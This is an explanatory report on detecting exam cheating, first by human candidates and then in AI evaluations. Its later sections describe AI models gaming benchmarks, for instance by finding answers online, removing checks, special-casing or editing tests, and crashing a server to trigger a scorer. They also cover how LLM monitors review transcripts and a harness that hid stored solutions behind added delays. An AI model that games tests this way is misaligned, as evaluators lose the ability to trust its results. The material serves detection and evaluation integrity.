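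Even an expert needs time to do a difficult calculation, but recalling a memorised answer takes only a few seconds. Speed alone is weak evidence of cheating because some people read fast and others guess when time is short. It is better to compare the same person's speed on leaked and secure questions. Sinharay (2020), in *Detection of Item Preknowledge Using Response Times*, proposes a statistic for that difference. If the person had no prior knowledge of the leaked questions, the statistic follows the standard normal distribution, so an analyst can choose a threshold for a desired false-positive rate.

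Suppose a candidate averages 70 seconds on the secure questions and 20 seconds on the leaked ones, after adjusting for how long other people needed. Natural reading speed wouldn't explain the gap, because a fast reader would have been quick on both. The gap could still have an innocent explanation. The leaked questions may all have come at the end, when the candidate was running out of time, or they may have covered a topic the candidate practises every day at work. Checking whether the fast answers were correct helps test the first explanation, since rushed guesses are mostly wrong.

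This comparison requires the analyst to know which questions leaked. Sometimes investigators find a copy of the stolen material, but often they have only a rumour. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Mixture Response Model for Identifying Item Preknowledge* that most methods based on candidates' answers assume the leaked questions are known. If that assumption is wrong, the method may compare two sets of questions that have both leaked, which shrinks the difference it relies on.

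Screening can also miss candidates who saw only a few questions in advance. Xin, Qin and Dong (2026), in *Speed Difference Detection Based on Response Time Data*, found that their method needs a candidate to have known at least 20 percent of the questions, which is 12 on a 60-question exam. Someone who bought eight could escape detection and still pass because of them. The researchers also expected the proportion of candidates who knew questions in advance to have little effect on how the method performs, though it greatly affects how many of the flagged candidates are guilty.

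*Detecting Item Preknowledge in Longitudinally-Collected Assessment Data* (Myers, 2025) adapts statistics for detecting sudden changes in behaviour to find out whether and when a candidate began to answer with prior knowledge of the questions. The method suits repeated testing, such as when professionals answer some questions every few months to keep a certificate. A sudden change could also mean that the person took a good course, so the date of the change is useful mainly if investigators can compare it with the date of a known leak.

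#### Help from an AI model during a remote exam

A candidate who sits an exam at home can photograph the questions with a phone and ask an AI model for the answers. This weakens several of the methods above. A candidate who uses the model for every question may not show the odd pattern of failing easy questions while getting hard ones right. The response times may also look ordinary, since getting each answer from the model and copying it out takes a while. The times may be suspiciously similar for easy and hard questions, but a candidate who knows this can wait longer before answering the hard ones.

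Similar answers are harder to interpret when candidates can consult AI models. Two strangers in different countries who use the same model may give the same unusual wrong answer. Their ω could be high without any contact between them, and a search of their messages would find no evidence of collusion. An analyst can look for model use by giving the exam to several popular models and comparing each candidate's mistakes with theirs. But people and models may choose the same wrong option for the same reason, so the analyst needs to estimate how many matches to expect from a candidate who didn't use a model, just as ω accounts for the matches expected without copying.

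Some institutions screen essays with software that estimates whether a person or a model wrote the text. A false-positive rate measured on essays by native speakers may not hold for people writing in a second language, and the detection rate may differ for models newer than those tested. The software is even less likely to detect cheating when a candidate gets ideas from a model but writes the sentences alone.

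### How often a flag is right

A false-positive rate of 0.1 percent means that a screen flags about one in every 1,000 honest candidates. The probability that a flagged candidate cheated also depends on how common cheating is, so a flag does not make guilt 99.9 percent certain.

Suppose 100,000 people take an exam, and a method flags half of those who copy and 0.1 percent of those who don't. If 1 percent copy, the method flags 500 of the 1,000 copiers and 99 of the 99,000 honest candidates. If only 0.1 percent copy, it flags 50 of the 100 copiers and about 100 of the 99,900 honest candidates.

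| | 1% copy | 0.1% copy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Copiers flagged | 500 | 50 |
| Honest candidates flagged | 99 | about 100 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 83% | about 33% |

An examiner who used the method in both exams and treated every flag as proof of copying would be right five times out of six in one exam but only one time out of three in the other. The examiner couldn't detect this difference from the method or the flagged papers, because it comes from the true rate of copying, which the examiner usually doesn't know.

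A stricter threshold makes flags more reliable but misses more copiers. Suppose it cuts the false-positive rate to 0.01 percent and the detection rate to 25 percent. In the exam where 0.1 percent copy, it would flag 25 of the 100 copiers and miss the other 75. It would also flag about 10 people who didn't copy, so about 71 percent of the flags would be correct.

When candidates can use AI in remote exams, the main problem may be missed cheating rather than false flags. Suppose 20 percent of 1,000 candidates use a model, and software detects 30 percent of them while flagging 2 percent of honest candidates. It will flag 60 users and 16 honest candidates. Most flags are correct, but 140 users go undetected, so an exam board that removed the 60 still could not trust the remaining scores. These rates are invented for illustration, but high prevalence combined with weak detection always produces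 this pattern.

Independent evidence, such as a seating plan in a suspected copying case, can turn a doubtful flag into a strong one. If a copier has to sit within sight of the source, an examiner can set aside every flagged pair who sat at opposite ends of the hall. This check works best when the analyst searched all pairs without regard to seating. It works less well if classmates sit together, because the people most likely to give matching answers without copying are then also the most likely to be neighbours.

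A careful examiner also asks what else should be true if a flagged candidate copied. With nearly every kind of cheating, the candidate should score lower without the outside help.

### Testing again

In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt developed a method of screening for teachers who cheat. They analysed answers from Chicago pupils in grades 3 to 7 between 1993 and 2000, covering more than 40,000 classes, and looked for unexpected changes in scores combined with suspicious patterns of answers.

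If a teacher alters the answer sheets, the class makes an unusually large gain this year and an unusually small one next year, when the help is gone. Pupils of an excellent teacher should keep more of what they learned. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class by its average gain, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest, and calculated

score signal = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

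The answer signal combined four measures. The first identified the block of identical answers on consecutive questions that was least likely to have arisen by chance. The second measured how similar the class's answers were across the whole test, and the third measured whether that similarity was concentrated in certain questions. The fourth measured how often pupils missed easy questions but got hard ones right. The researchers ranked classes on each measure and summed the squared ranks, which gives the most weight to extreme classes.

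Neither suspicious answers nor large swings in scores are conclusive, but the two were almost unrelated in ordinary classes. Among the roughly three-quarters of classes with the least suspicious answers, the share with large swings rose only slightly as answers became more suspicious, but it rose sharply among the most suspicious classes. Jacob and Levitt extrapolated the slight rise to those classes and attributed the excess above it to cheating. They estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5 percent of classes each year.

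This method estimates how many classes cheated without deciding which ones. It assumes that, without cheating, the gentle slope would have continued to the end, which nobody can observe directly. When the researchers shuffled pupils at random into imaginary classes, they found no sign of cheating, so the method does not automatically produce one. Classes that looked suspicious in one subject were far more likely to look suspicious in others.

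Their simulations suggest that the method misses a lot of cheating. When they changed three consecutive answers to the right ones for a quarter of a class, it detected the change only 4 percent of the time. When they changed six answers for half the class, it detected fewer than 60 percent of cases. They also simulated an excellent teacher who helped half the class answer six more questions correctly, mostly the easier ones that the pupils had been getting wrong. The method wrongly labelled that teacher a cheat 2 percent of the time.

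#### The Chicago retest

In 2002, Arne Duncan, the head of the Chicago public schools, invited the two economists to help choose classes for a retest, which *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes. Three to four weeks after the spring test, trained staff from the district's accountability office gave 117 classes a different version of it and guarded the answer sheets closely. The following year's scores did not exist yet, so the researchers had to base their predictions on past scores, the latest gains and answer patterns.

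The researchers also retested classes with large gains but unsuspicious answers, which they took to have good teachers, and classes picked at random. They needed these for comparison because even an honest class's score could fall on the retest. Pupils were told that the retest would not affect them, so they might have made less effort, and a class with a very high spring score may have been partly lucky the first time. The table gives the average change between the spring test and the retest, on a scale where a typical pupil gains about 15 points in a school year.

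| Classes | Number | Reading | Mathematics |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Suspicious answers and large gains | 51 | −16.2 | −10.7 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 21 | −8.8 | −10.5 |
| Anonymous tips | 4 | −6.8 | no retest |
| Large gains without suspicious answers | 17 | +0.5 | −3.3 |
| Chosen at random | 24 | −2.3 (subjects combined) | −2.3 (subjects combined) |

The classes with both signals lost more than a year's progress in reading. Low effort can explain little of that loss, because the apparently good teachers' classes lost nothing. The comparison is strong evidence that suspicious answers help to separate false gains from real ones, which a head teacher could not have done from the gains alone.

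The retest did not confirm every suspicion. The largest fall in reading among the classes of apparently good teachers was seven points. More than 80 percent of the classes with both signals fell further, but the rest did not. In mathematics, the classes with both signals kept an above-average gain after the retest. Jacob and Levitt thought this was because their 2002 method relied partly on large gains and so tended to pick up some classes that had really improved.

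Anonymous callers had named four classes, none of which would have qualified for retesting based on the statistics. On the retest, their reading scores fell by 6.8 points but were still well above average. Four classes are too few to show how reliable such tips are, but the result supports checking tips even when the statistics look ordinary.

The researchers also used the retests to compare their four measures of suspicious answers. The best predictor of a fall in scores was pupils getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Scores in classes in the top 1 percent on that measure fell by about 10 points more than in unsuspicious classes. Identical blocks of answers predicted a much smaller fall. These results are for whole classes, where an odd pattern repeated across many pupils is more informative than the same pattern in one candidate. The sample was also unusual, since most of the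 retested classes were already under suspicion.

Chicago's officials then investigated the 29 classes with the steepest falls by examining erasures and visiting the schools. A steep fall didn't show who was responsible, and at two schools the retests suggested that it was administrators rather than individual teachers. The district used the results to begin disciplinary action against some staff.

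#### Retesting one person

The Chicago results are averages over whole classes, and a single candidate's score varies much more. Suppose a person's score varies from one sitting to the next with a standard deviation of 4 points. The difference between two sittings then has a standard deviation of 4 × √2, or about 5.7, and about 8 percent of honest candidates will fall by eight points or more. For the average of 25 candidates, the difference has a standard deviation of only about 1.1, so a fall of eight points would be extremely unlikely to happen by chance.

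Delaying a retest makes a drop in score harder to interpret. A candidate who revised hard for a test in May could have forgotten a good deal by September. Illness or fear of an accusation can also lower a score. Someone who cheated may show no drop, either because they learned the material over the summer or because they are a strong candidate who copied only two answers. A good retest therefore takes place soon, with new questions of the same difficulty and close supervision. Ideally, some people who are not under suspicion also take it, to show how much scores change without cheating.

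A retest under secure conditions also gives useful evidence of whether someone can do the job, even if nobody ever establishes what happened in the first exam. That can matter more in practice than whether they cheated. When the US Air Force retested its missile officers after the cheating at Malmstrom, it needed to know whether the people on duty were competent.

### Asking students about their own work

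A student cannot easily redo an essay, a computer program or a dissertation under supervision, but an examiner can question the student about it in person. Like a retest, this checks for abilities that someone who did the work should have and someone who only handed it in may lack, in a setting where outside help is hard to get.

Suppose a student submits a program that schedules appointments for a clinic. The examiner might ask what it does if two patients request the same time, then ask the student to change it to put urgent cases first. A student who wrote the program may have forgotten details but can usually find the relevant lines and reason about them. Asking for a textbook definition would be less useful, since it tests whether the student revised and gives little evidence of who wrote the program.

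Oral examinations are less reliable than they seem. Some students freeze, and those working in a second language may understand an argument but explain it badly. A stammer or a poor memory can sound like evasion to an examiner who already expects guilt. Good answers don't prove innocence either, because a student who bought an essay, or got one from an AI model, can spend an evening studying it. In a remote interview, the examiner also has to make sure the student isn't getting answers from a model.

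Some of these problems are easier to control if the examiner plans the questions in advance and asks every student questions of similar difficulty. The examiner can interview some unflagged students as well as the flagged ones, without being told which are which. The unflagged students serve as a comparison group, like those in the Chicago retest, and their interviews show how many honest students struggle to explain their own work.

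An oral check, even an imperfect one, can greatly improve on a flag alone. In the exam where 50 of the 150 flagged candidates had cheated, if 80 percent of cheats and 10 percent of honest candidates do badly when questioned, 40 cheats and 10 honest candidates will do badly. The share of guilty people rises from a third of those flagged to 80 percent of those who also do badly when questioned, but ten honest people have still failed both checks. This calculation assumes that the software and the examiner make unrelated mistakes. If the software wrongly flags people who write in a second language, and the examiner then marks them down for hesitant speech, the two results are closer to one piece of evidence counted twice.

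## Finding cheating in AI evaluations

An evaluator who suspects an AI model of cheating often has a transcript of everything it did, including each command it ran and each web page it opened, while an examiner who suspects a student usually has only the finished paper. The evaluator can therefore look up what the model did instead of inferring it from odd answers. The transcript is much less useful for finding cheating by the developer, who may have trained the model on the test questions months earlier or entered a different model from the one the public can use. Investigators therefore need different methods for the model and for whoever submitted it.

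### Reading transcripts with AI monitors

The first obstacle is the amount of text to read. In an early analysis, UK AISI ran agents based on nine models on 71 hacking puzzles, which produced 6,390 transcripts. *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts*, which describes the same study, reports that many contained more than 10,000 words. If the average were 10,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 4,260 hours to read them all, or more than two years of full-time work. Reading a sample is quicker but easily misses rare behaviour. If a model cheats in one run out of 300, a random sample of 50 transcripts will contain no cheating about 85 percent of the time.

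CAISI had the same problem with its own archive, so it built a tool that uses other AI models as monitors. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes the tool, which has a separate set of rules for each benchmark. The rules list the known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore, plus an "other" category for methods nobody had thought of. On a hacking puzzle, for instance, the rules allow reading a program's manual but not a walkthrough of that puzzle. The monitor also marks whether the cheating led directly to a successful solution.

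CAISI deliberately made its early monitors too sensitive. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests asking monitors to flag every internet search, or every successful solution that differs from the expected one. Many of those flags will be false, since agents in CAISI's tests used the internet mostly to install software. But a person can dismiss a false flag fairly quickly, while nobody will look again at a transcript that no monitor flagged. CAISI's staff read the flagged transcripts, identified which kinds of flag were mistaken and narrowed the rules.

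Monitors also need a description of what an honest solution looks like. In the hacking puzzles, the solver has to find a secret string of text, which can be hidden in so many ways that finding it honestly can look like cheating. CAISI found that its monitors became much more reliable on these puzzles when it gave them the intended solution. It also had to tell them whether the run had passed, because they had difficulty determining this from the transcript.

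Three monitors then read each transcript independently. For any cheating it finds, each monitor gives a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI counted a detection if the average score was at least 5. Scores of 9, 5 and 1 would just qualify, despite the wide disagreement. CAISI used disagreements like this to find unclear rules. Agreement among the three monitors is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent witnesses, because the monitors all follow the same rules and may miss the same things. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a joint guide by staff of AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations, also warns that models sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models. An evaluator should be wary of using a developer's older model as the only monitor of its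 new one.

Finally, people check the monitor's flags. Dubois and colleagues note that monitors sometimes report content that clearly isn't in the transcript, so it helps to make them cite the passage. CAISI's staff reviewed every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported and saved their verdicts, which they can use to test later versions of the tool. An evaluator who switches to a different monitor model needs such verdicts, because the new model may apply the same rules differently. Ideally, the reviewers don't know what the monitor decided.

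CAISI also found problems with some of its rules for the agents. It had never told models not to look up solutions to Cybench, its set of hacking puzzles. On another benchmark, it had forbidden them to look up "any additional information" about a software flaw, even though it considered downloading the program's source code reasonable. Clearer instructions reduced the number of false flags.

Some useful checks don't need an AI monitor. Dubois and colleagues recommend reading successful runs that took suspiciously few steps, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easier ones, much as an analyst would look for odd patterns in a person's test answers. Searching for telltale words is less dependable. When Dubois and colleagues looked for runs in which a model had refused a task, searching for phrases such as "not able" found a few refusals but missed clear ones that were worded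 differently. Such a search can easily find a model that writes about its plan to hack the scorer, but it can miss one that hacks the scorer without mentioning it.

### What CAISI found

CAISI applied its tool to old transcripts from several benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from past hacking competitions, and competitors have published solutions to many of them. SWE-bench Verified requires agents to fix real bugs in open-source software, and later versions of the software no longer have these bugs. On CVE-Bench, an agent must exploit a particular known vulnerability to produce an effect on a server, such as making it unresponsive. The table combines CAISI's published counts with the percentages from Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*.

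| Benchmark | Successful cheating | Cases | Share of all runs (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Cybench, 40 tasks | Found the answer online | GPT-5: 3, o3: 1 | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Consulted a newer version of the code | o3: 2 | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Passed the tests without a general fix | o4-mini: 5 | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's version, 15 tasks | Produced the effect without the intended vulnerability | Several models | 4.8% |

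The percentages combine all the models, which hides differences between them. Five models attempted each SWE-bench task once, making 2,490 runs. The five cases from OpenAI's o4-mini are 0.2 percent of all those runs but 1 percent of o4-mini's runs. In some, it removed a check from the program, and in others it added special handling for the test cases. On Cybench, the number of attempts varied between models, so three cases for GPT-5 and one for o3 are too few to show that GPT-5 was more likely to cheat.

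On CVE-Bench, the cheating was concentrated in certain tasks, and models from both OpenAI and Anthropic found the same loopholes. In one example, GPT-4o overwhelmed the server with data, and the scorer counted this as a success because it checked only whether the server had stopped responding.

All these figures are minimums, because CAISI's staff confirmed the successful cases but may have missed others. They are also for models from 2025 and earlier, tested on benchmarks that CAISI has since made harder to cheat on.

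Models tried to cheat far more often than they succeeded. All 14 models in CAISI's analysis tried to guess the secret string on at least one Cybench puzzle, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess worked. All five models on SWE-bench edited the test files in at least one run, and o4-mini did so eight times. These edits didn't affect the scores because the scoring system restores the original tests before grading. On CVE-Bench, seven models weakened the protections in a practice copy of the target program. CAISI presumed they were trying to change the program on the real server, but it had supplied the copy for examination and testing, so some of these edits may have been innocent experiments.

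Failed attempts to cheat don't inflate a score, so someone checking only whether the score is valid can ignore them. But they matter for understanding how the model behaves, because the number of successful attempts depends heavily on how well the evaluator secured the test. If the scoring system had not restored SWE-bench's original test files, some of those edits might well have produced passes without any change in the model.

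An evaluator can also overlook a leak in the test itself. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench answer in a configuration file where somebody had left it by accident. In SWE-bench Verified, the stored history of a project sometimes included later changes to the code. CAISI saw Anthropic's Opus 4 look at these changes, but never at the official fix for the bug it was working on. Other users had found this leak first, and because SWE-bench publishes the transcripts of leaderboard entries, they could estimate how much it had affected past results.

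### From flags to a cheating rate

CAISI could check its flags by hand because there were few successful cases. An evaluator with thousands of flags may be able to check only a sample, and will need to estimate the true rate of cheating from the monitor's error rates. The monitor's sensitivity is its detection rate, and its specificity is one minus its false-positive rate. Flags come from both cheating and honest runs:

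flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and researchers have long used it to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI models that mark answers as correct or incorrect. The arithmetic is the same for monitors that label runs as cheating or honest.

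Suppose a monitor with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 98 percent flags 10 percent of runs. The estimated rate of cheating is (0.10 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1), or 0.08 / 0.78, which is about 10.3 percent. In 1,000 runs, that would mean about 103 cheating runs and 897 honest ones. The monitor would flag about 82 of the cheating runs and 18 of the honest ones, for a total of 100. The raw rate is close to the estimate only because the 18 false flags nearly offset the 21 missed cheats.

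The two errors usually don't cancel this closely. If the same monitor flagged 3 percent of runs, the corrected rate would be 1.3 percent, and most flags would be false. If it flagged 30 percent, the corrected rate would be about 36 percent. With these error rates, the raw figure is too high when fewer than about 9 percent of runs involve cheating, and too low when more do. If the monitor flagged 1 percent of runs, the formula would give a negative number. The evaluator would then report zero, but should also suspect that the monitor wrongly flags fewer than the assumed 2 percent of honest runs.

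#### How precise the estimate is

An evaluator estimates sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of runs that people have labelled by hand. The smaller this set, the less certain the corrected rate. Writing f for the flagged rate, t for the corrected rate, s for sensitivity and c for specificity, Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − t)²c(1 − c)/m₀ + t²s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

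Here n is the number of runs the monitor has read, m₀ is the number of honest runs in the calibration set, and m₁ is the number of cheating runs in it.

Suppose the monitor in the example was run on 5,000 runs, and its error rates were estimated from 200 honest runs, of which it flagged four, and 50 cheating runs, of which it flagged 40. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true cheating rate is about 7 to 13 percent. Well over half of the variance comes from labelling only 200 honest runs, and less than a sixth comes from the 5,000 runs. Labelling a few hundred more honest runs would therefore improve the estimate more than running the monitor on another 50,000 transcripts, which would barely help. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then using it to decide how to divide the remaining labelling between honest and cheating runs.

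The calibration runs also have to be separate from the runs whose rate the evaluator is estimating, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) assumes in its analysis of the formula. An evaluator who rewrites the rules until the monitor agrees with every stored label will overestimate the monitor's accuracy if they measure it on those same labels.

#### When the sensitivity is unknown

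Sensitivity is harder to measure than specificity, because it depends on cheating that the monitor missed. If the evaluator in the example knew only the specificity, they could be sure only of a minimum for the true rate of cheating. The true rate would be 8.2 percent (0.08 / 0.98) if the monitor caught all cheating, and 16.7 percent if it caught half. An honest evaluator would report a range, or "at least 8 percent", rather than pick a convenient sensitivity.

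The calculation is simpler if people have checked every flag and removed the false ones, as with CAISI's successful cases. The true rate is the confirmed rate divided by the sensitivity. If CAISI's tool had caught half of the successful cheating on CVE-Bench, the confirmed rate of 4.8 percent would mean a true rate of 9.6 percent.

Dubois and colleagues recommend having people read a sample of the transcripts that the monitor did not flag, to find cases it missed. Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 of 10,000 runs and people confirm 820 of them as cheating. They also read 200 of the 9,000 unflagged runs and find four that involved cheating. That suggests the monitor missed about 180 cases among the 9,000, for a sensitivity of about 82 percent. Because this estimate rests on only four cases, the plausible range is roughly 50 to 450 missed cases, which puts the sensitivity between 64 and 94 percent.

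An evaluator can get more cheating runs for testing a monitor by writing artificial ones or by telling a model to cheat. Both methods take little effort, but a monitor may detect an obvious planted shortcut and miss a subtle real one. Human readers can also miss subtle cheating, and when they miss the same cases as the monitor, the estimate of its sensitivity will be too high.

#### Comparing two models

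*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that measuring a monitor's error rates on one model and reusing them for another can reverse a comparison between the two. Suppose model A cheats in 10 percent of runs and explains its plans openly, so the monitor catches 80 percent of its cheating. Model B cheats in 15 percent of runs but comments on its work less, so the monitor catches only 40 percent. If the monitor also wrongly flags 2 percent of honest runs from each model, it flags 9.8 percent of A's runs and 7.7 percent of B's. Correcting both figures with A's error rates gives 10 percent for A and 7.3 percent for B. B then appears to cheat less than A, and the correction makes B's wrong figure seem more trustworthy.

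Fiedler found a reversal of this kind in real data from AI judges that marked answers to questions from a knowledge benchmark. He measures a judge's quality by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. On biology questions, one judge's quality was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. An evaluator who assumes that such a judge has the same error rates for both models can conclude with high confidence that the better model is worse.

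That measure of quality is also the denominator of the correction formula, so a poor monitor makes the estimate very unstable. If a monitor flags 30 percent of cheating runs and 25 percent of honest ones, the denominator is 0.05, and a change of one percentage point in the flagged rate moves the estimate by 20 points. In that case the evaluator needs a better monitor, because more elaborate statistics won't make the estimate stable.

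### Test questions in the training data

Transcripts seldom reveal training contamination. A model that has memorised an answer can still write out plausible working, and the log will contain no forbidden download. If the evaluator wrote the questions after the developer finished training the model, the developer cannot have trained on them. But new questions don't prevent solution contamination, as CAISI points out.

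One established method is to write new questions that match the old ones in topic, style and difficulty, then compare the model's scores on the two sets. GSM1k, a 2024 set of school arithmetic problems, did this for the popular public benchmark GSM8K.

Suppose a model answers 90 percent of 1,000 old questions correctly but only 84 percent of 1,000 new ones. The six-point difference has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But the new questions may be harder. To check, the evaluator can give both sets to a model that finished training before the old questions were published. If that model also drops five points, only about one point of the first model's drop is left to explain, and that could easily be chance. The older model serves as a comparison, as the randomly chosen classes did in Chicago's retest.

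This test works best when a developer has trained on most of the benchmark. If the training data included a tenth of the old questions and the model memorised them all, its score would rise from 84 to about 85.6 percent, too small a change to distinguish from chance. An investigator could compare the model's scores on the leaked questions with its scores on the rest, but would need to know which questions had leaked, as with human candidates.

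A second method uses the order of the questions. A benchmark's makers publish it as a file, usually with the questions in an arbitrary order. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, so the evaluator can compare the probability of the published order with that of, say, 999 random shuffles. If the model was not trained on the file, the published order is no more likely than any shuffle to get the highest probability. If the published order ranks first, the p-value is therefore one in 1,000.

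The order test can give strong evidence without new questions, but the evaluator needs access to the model's probabilities, which many companies don't offer. The original order also has to be arbitrary. If the benchmark's makers grouped the questions by topic or put the easy ones first, a model that never trained on the benchmark might still assign that order a higher probability because it reads more naturally. The test would also miss cheating by a developer who shuffled, translated or reworded the questions before training. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, an evaluator who applies the test to 50 models on 20 benchmarks should expect about one false alarm.

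Both methods suit short questions better than long agent tasks. Writing a convincing twin for a real software bug takes a lot of work, and a model may have learned the solution from the project's own code without seeing the benchmark. For agents, it is more practical to keep some tasks private from the start. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench includes both public and private tasks. If a model does much better on the public tasks than on private tasks of similar difficulty, it may have already seen solutions to the public ones.

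None of these tests reveals whether the developer trained on the questions deliberately. To find that out, an investigator needs the developer's records, such as data-filtering code and messages about the benchmark.

### Choosing which model to submit

A developer can also inflate a score by choosing carefully which model to enter. This has caused the most argument on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by LMArena. Visitors type in a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into scores. On the usual Elo scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64 percent of the votes between them.

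*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that some companies had tested many private variants on the Arena and published only the best. The researchers collected a sample of Arena contests between January and March 2025 and worked out which companies had supplied the anonymous models. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google had 10. Meta's total was 43 when the Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks was included. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the Arena, so they had an interest in the outcome, which they disclosed.

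How much a company gains this way is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated the process and give two figures, about 100 points from ten variants in their summary and about 50 points from twenty in the main text. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that both figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ, and that this assumption was not based on the Arena's data. It puts the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes come in. The objection is fair, and the discrepancy between the paper's two figures is another reason not to rely on either.

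Singh and colleagues also ran a real experiment, entering the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is within the expected noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that may discard the lower score can keep the one that was higher by chance.

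With intervals of about ±20 points, each score has a standard deviation of roughly 10, so the highest score among ten identical variants would be about 15 points too high on average. As LMArena says, new votes gradually reduce this error. The error shrinks more slowly if the published score still includes the votes from the private test. In that case, after 2,000 votes in testing and 2,000 since, about half of the boost remains. After the dispute, LMArena promised to mark such scores "provisional" until a model had received 2,000 new votes, but only if the company had tested more than ten variants in parallel.

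Luck is only part of the advantage, because variants also differ in how much voters like them, and a company that tests 27 can pick the most popular. New votes won't remove that gain, because the chosen model really is more popular on the Arena. LMArena regards this as a benefit, since it helps companies find their best model. That argument works only if Arena visitors prefer the models that also meet other users' needs.

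The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues call the private testing an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena says that it published the policy in March 2024, that any company may test as many variants as capacity allows, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models in 2025. If so, repeated testing gamed the leaderboard without breaking its rules. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that LMArena, in its first reply, stressed that it published scores only for publicly released models but did not address the main concern, which is that a company that can test dozens of models and hide the poor results has a strong incentive to do so.

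#### Llama 4 on the Arena

Meta's Llama 4 caused a second dispute in April 2025. The version that did well on the Arena was one Meta had labelled "experimental", not the Llama 4 Maverick model that people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of LMArena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters.

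LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests so that others could judge for themselves. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental model's answers in them were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena also tested the downloadable version, which is the most direct way to check for this kind of substitution. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a user's post that put the downloadable version in 32nd place.

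Meta defended itself by saying that it experiments with many versions and had optimised this one for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes, despite its headline, that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had used the "experimental" label. But readers couldn't tell from the label that the score belonged to a different model from the one they could download. Whether this was cheating or gaming depends on how clearly the Arena was meant for models that people could use, but in either case the score was poor evidence about the public model.

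Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The published contests already support this for the Arena, but LeCun was about to leave the company he was criticising, so an investigator would want to check the wider claim against the submission records.

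#### Training on the Arena's data

A company can also tailor a model to a test without training on its questions. Singh and colleagues trained models on varying amounts of data from the Arena and tested them on ArenaHard, a separate benchmark of similar questions. When they raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70 percent, the win rate rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the result does not show what would happen with human voters.

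A fresh set of questions in the same style would not expose this training, because the model would do well on those too. The evaluator would have to compare the model's performance on Arena-style questions with its performance on other kinds of task. Singh and colleagues found that the training gave little benefit on other tasks, which suggests that much of the gain was specific to Arena-style questions.

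### Harnesses that supply the answers

An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools. On some leaderboards, companies submit a whole agent, so an ordinary model can score very well if its harness contains the answers.

This happened on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. In March 2026, the developer of a competing agent examined an archived copy of OB-1, OpenBlock's agent, which was then in first place. *How to Achieve #1 on Terminal Bench* (Monk Z, 2026) reports that the software contained recorded solutions to 48 tasks. The harness prompted the model to consult the matching recording, then added delays so that the run seemed to take a normal amount of time.

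Monk Z had a clear motive to discredit a rival, but the main finding does not depend on his word alone. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity Update* confirms that OB-1 contained encrypted solutions. It also says that Terminal-Bench removed the agent from the leaderboard and that OpenBlock apologised publicly. It doesn't mention the delays, so that detail rests on Monk Z's reading of the code. He also says that somebody had deleted key parts of the software, which he could study only because an archive had kept a copy. A leaderboard that stores every submission itself would not have to rely on such an archive.

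If Monk Z is right about the delays, they would have hidden the cheating from a check of response times, just as a human candidate can wait before entering a memorised answer. The amount of text the model produced might be better evidence, since a model normally produces more text in half an hour of work than in half a minute.

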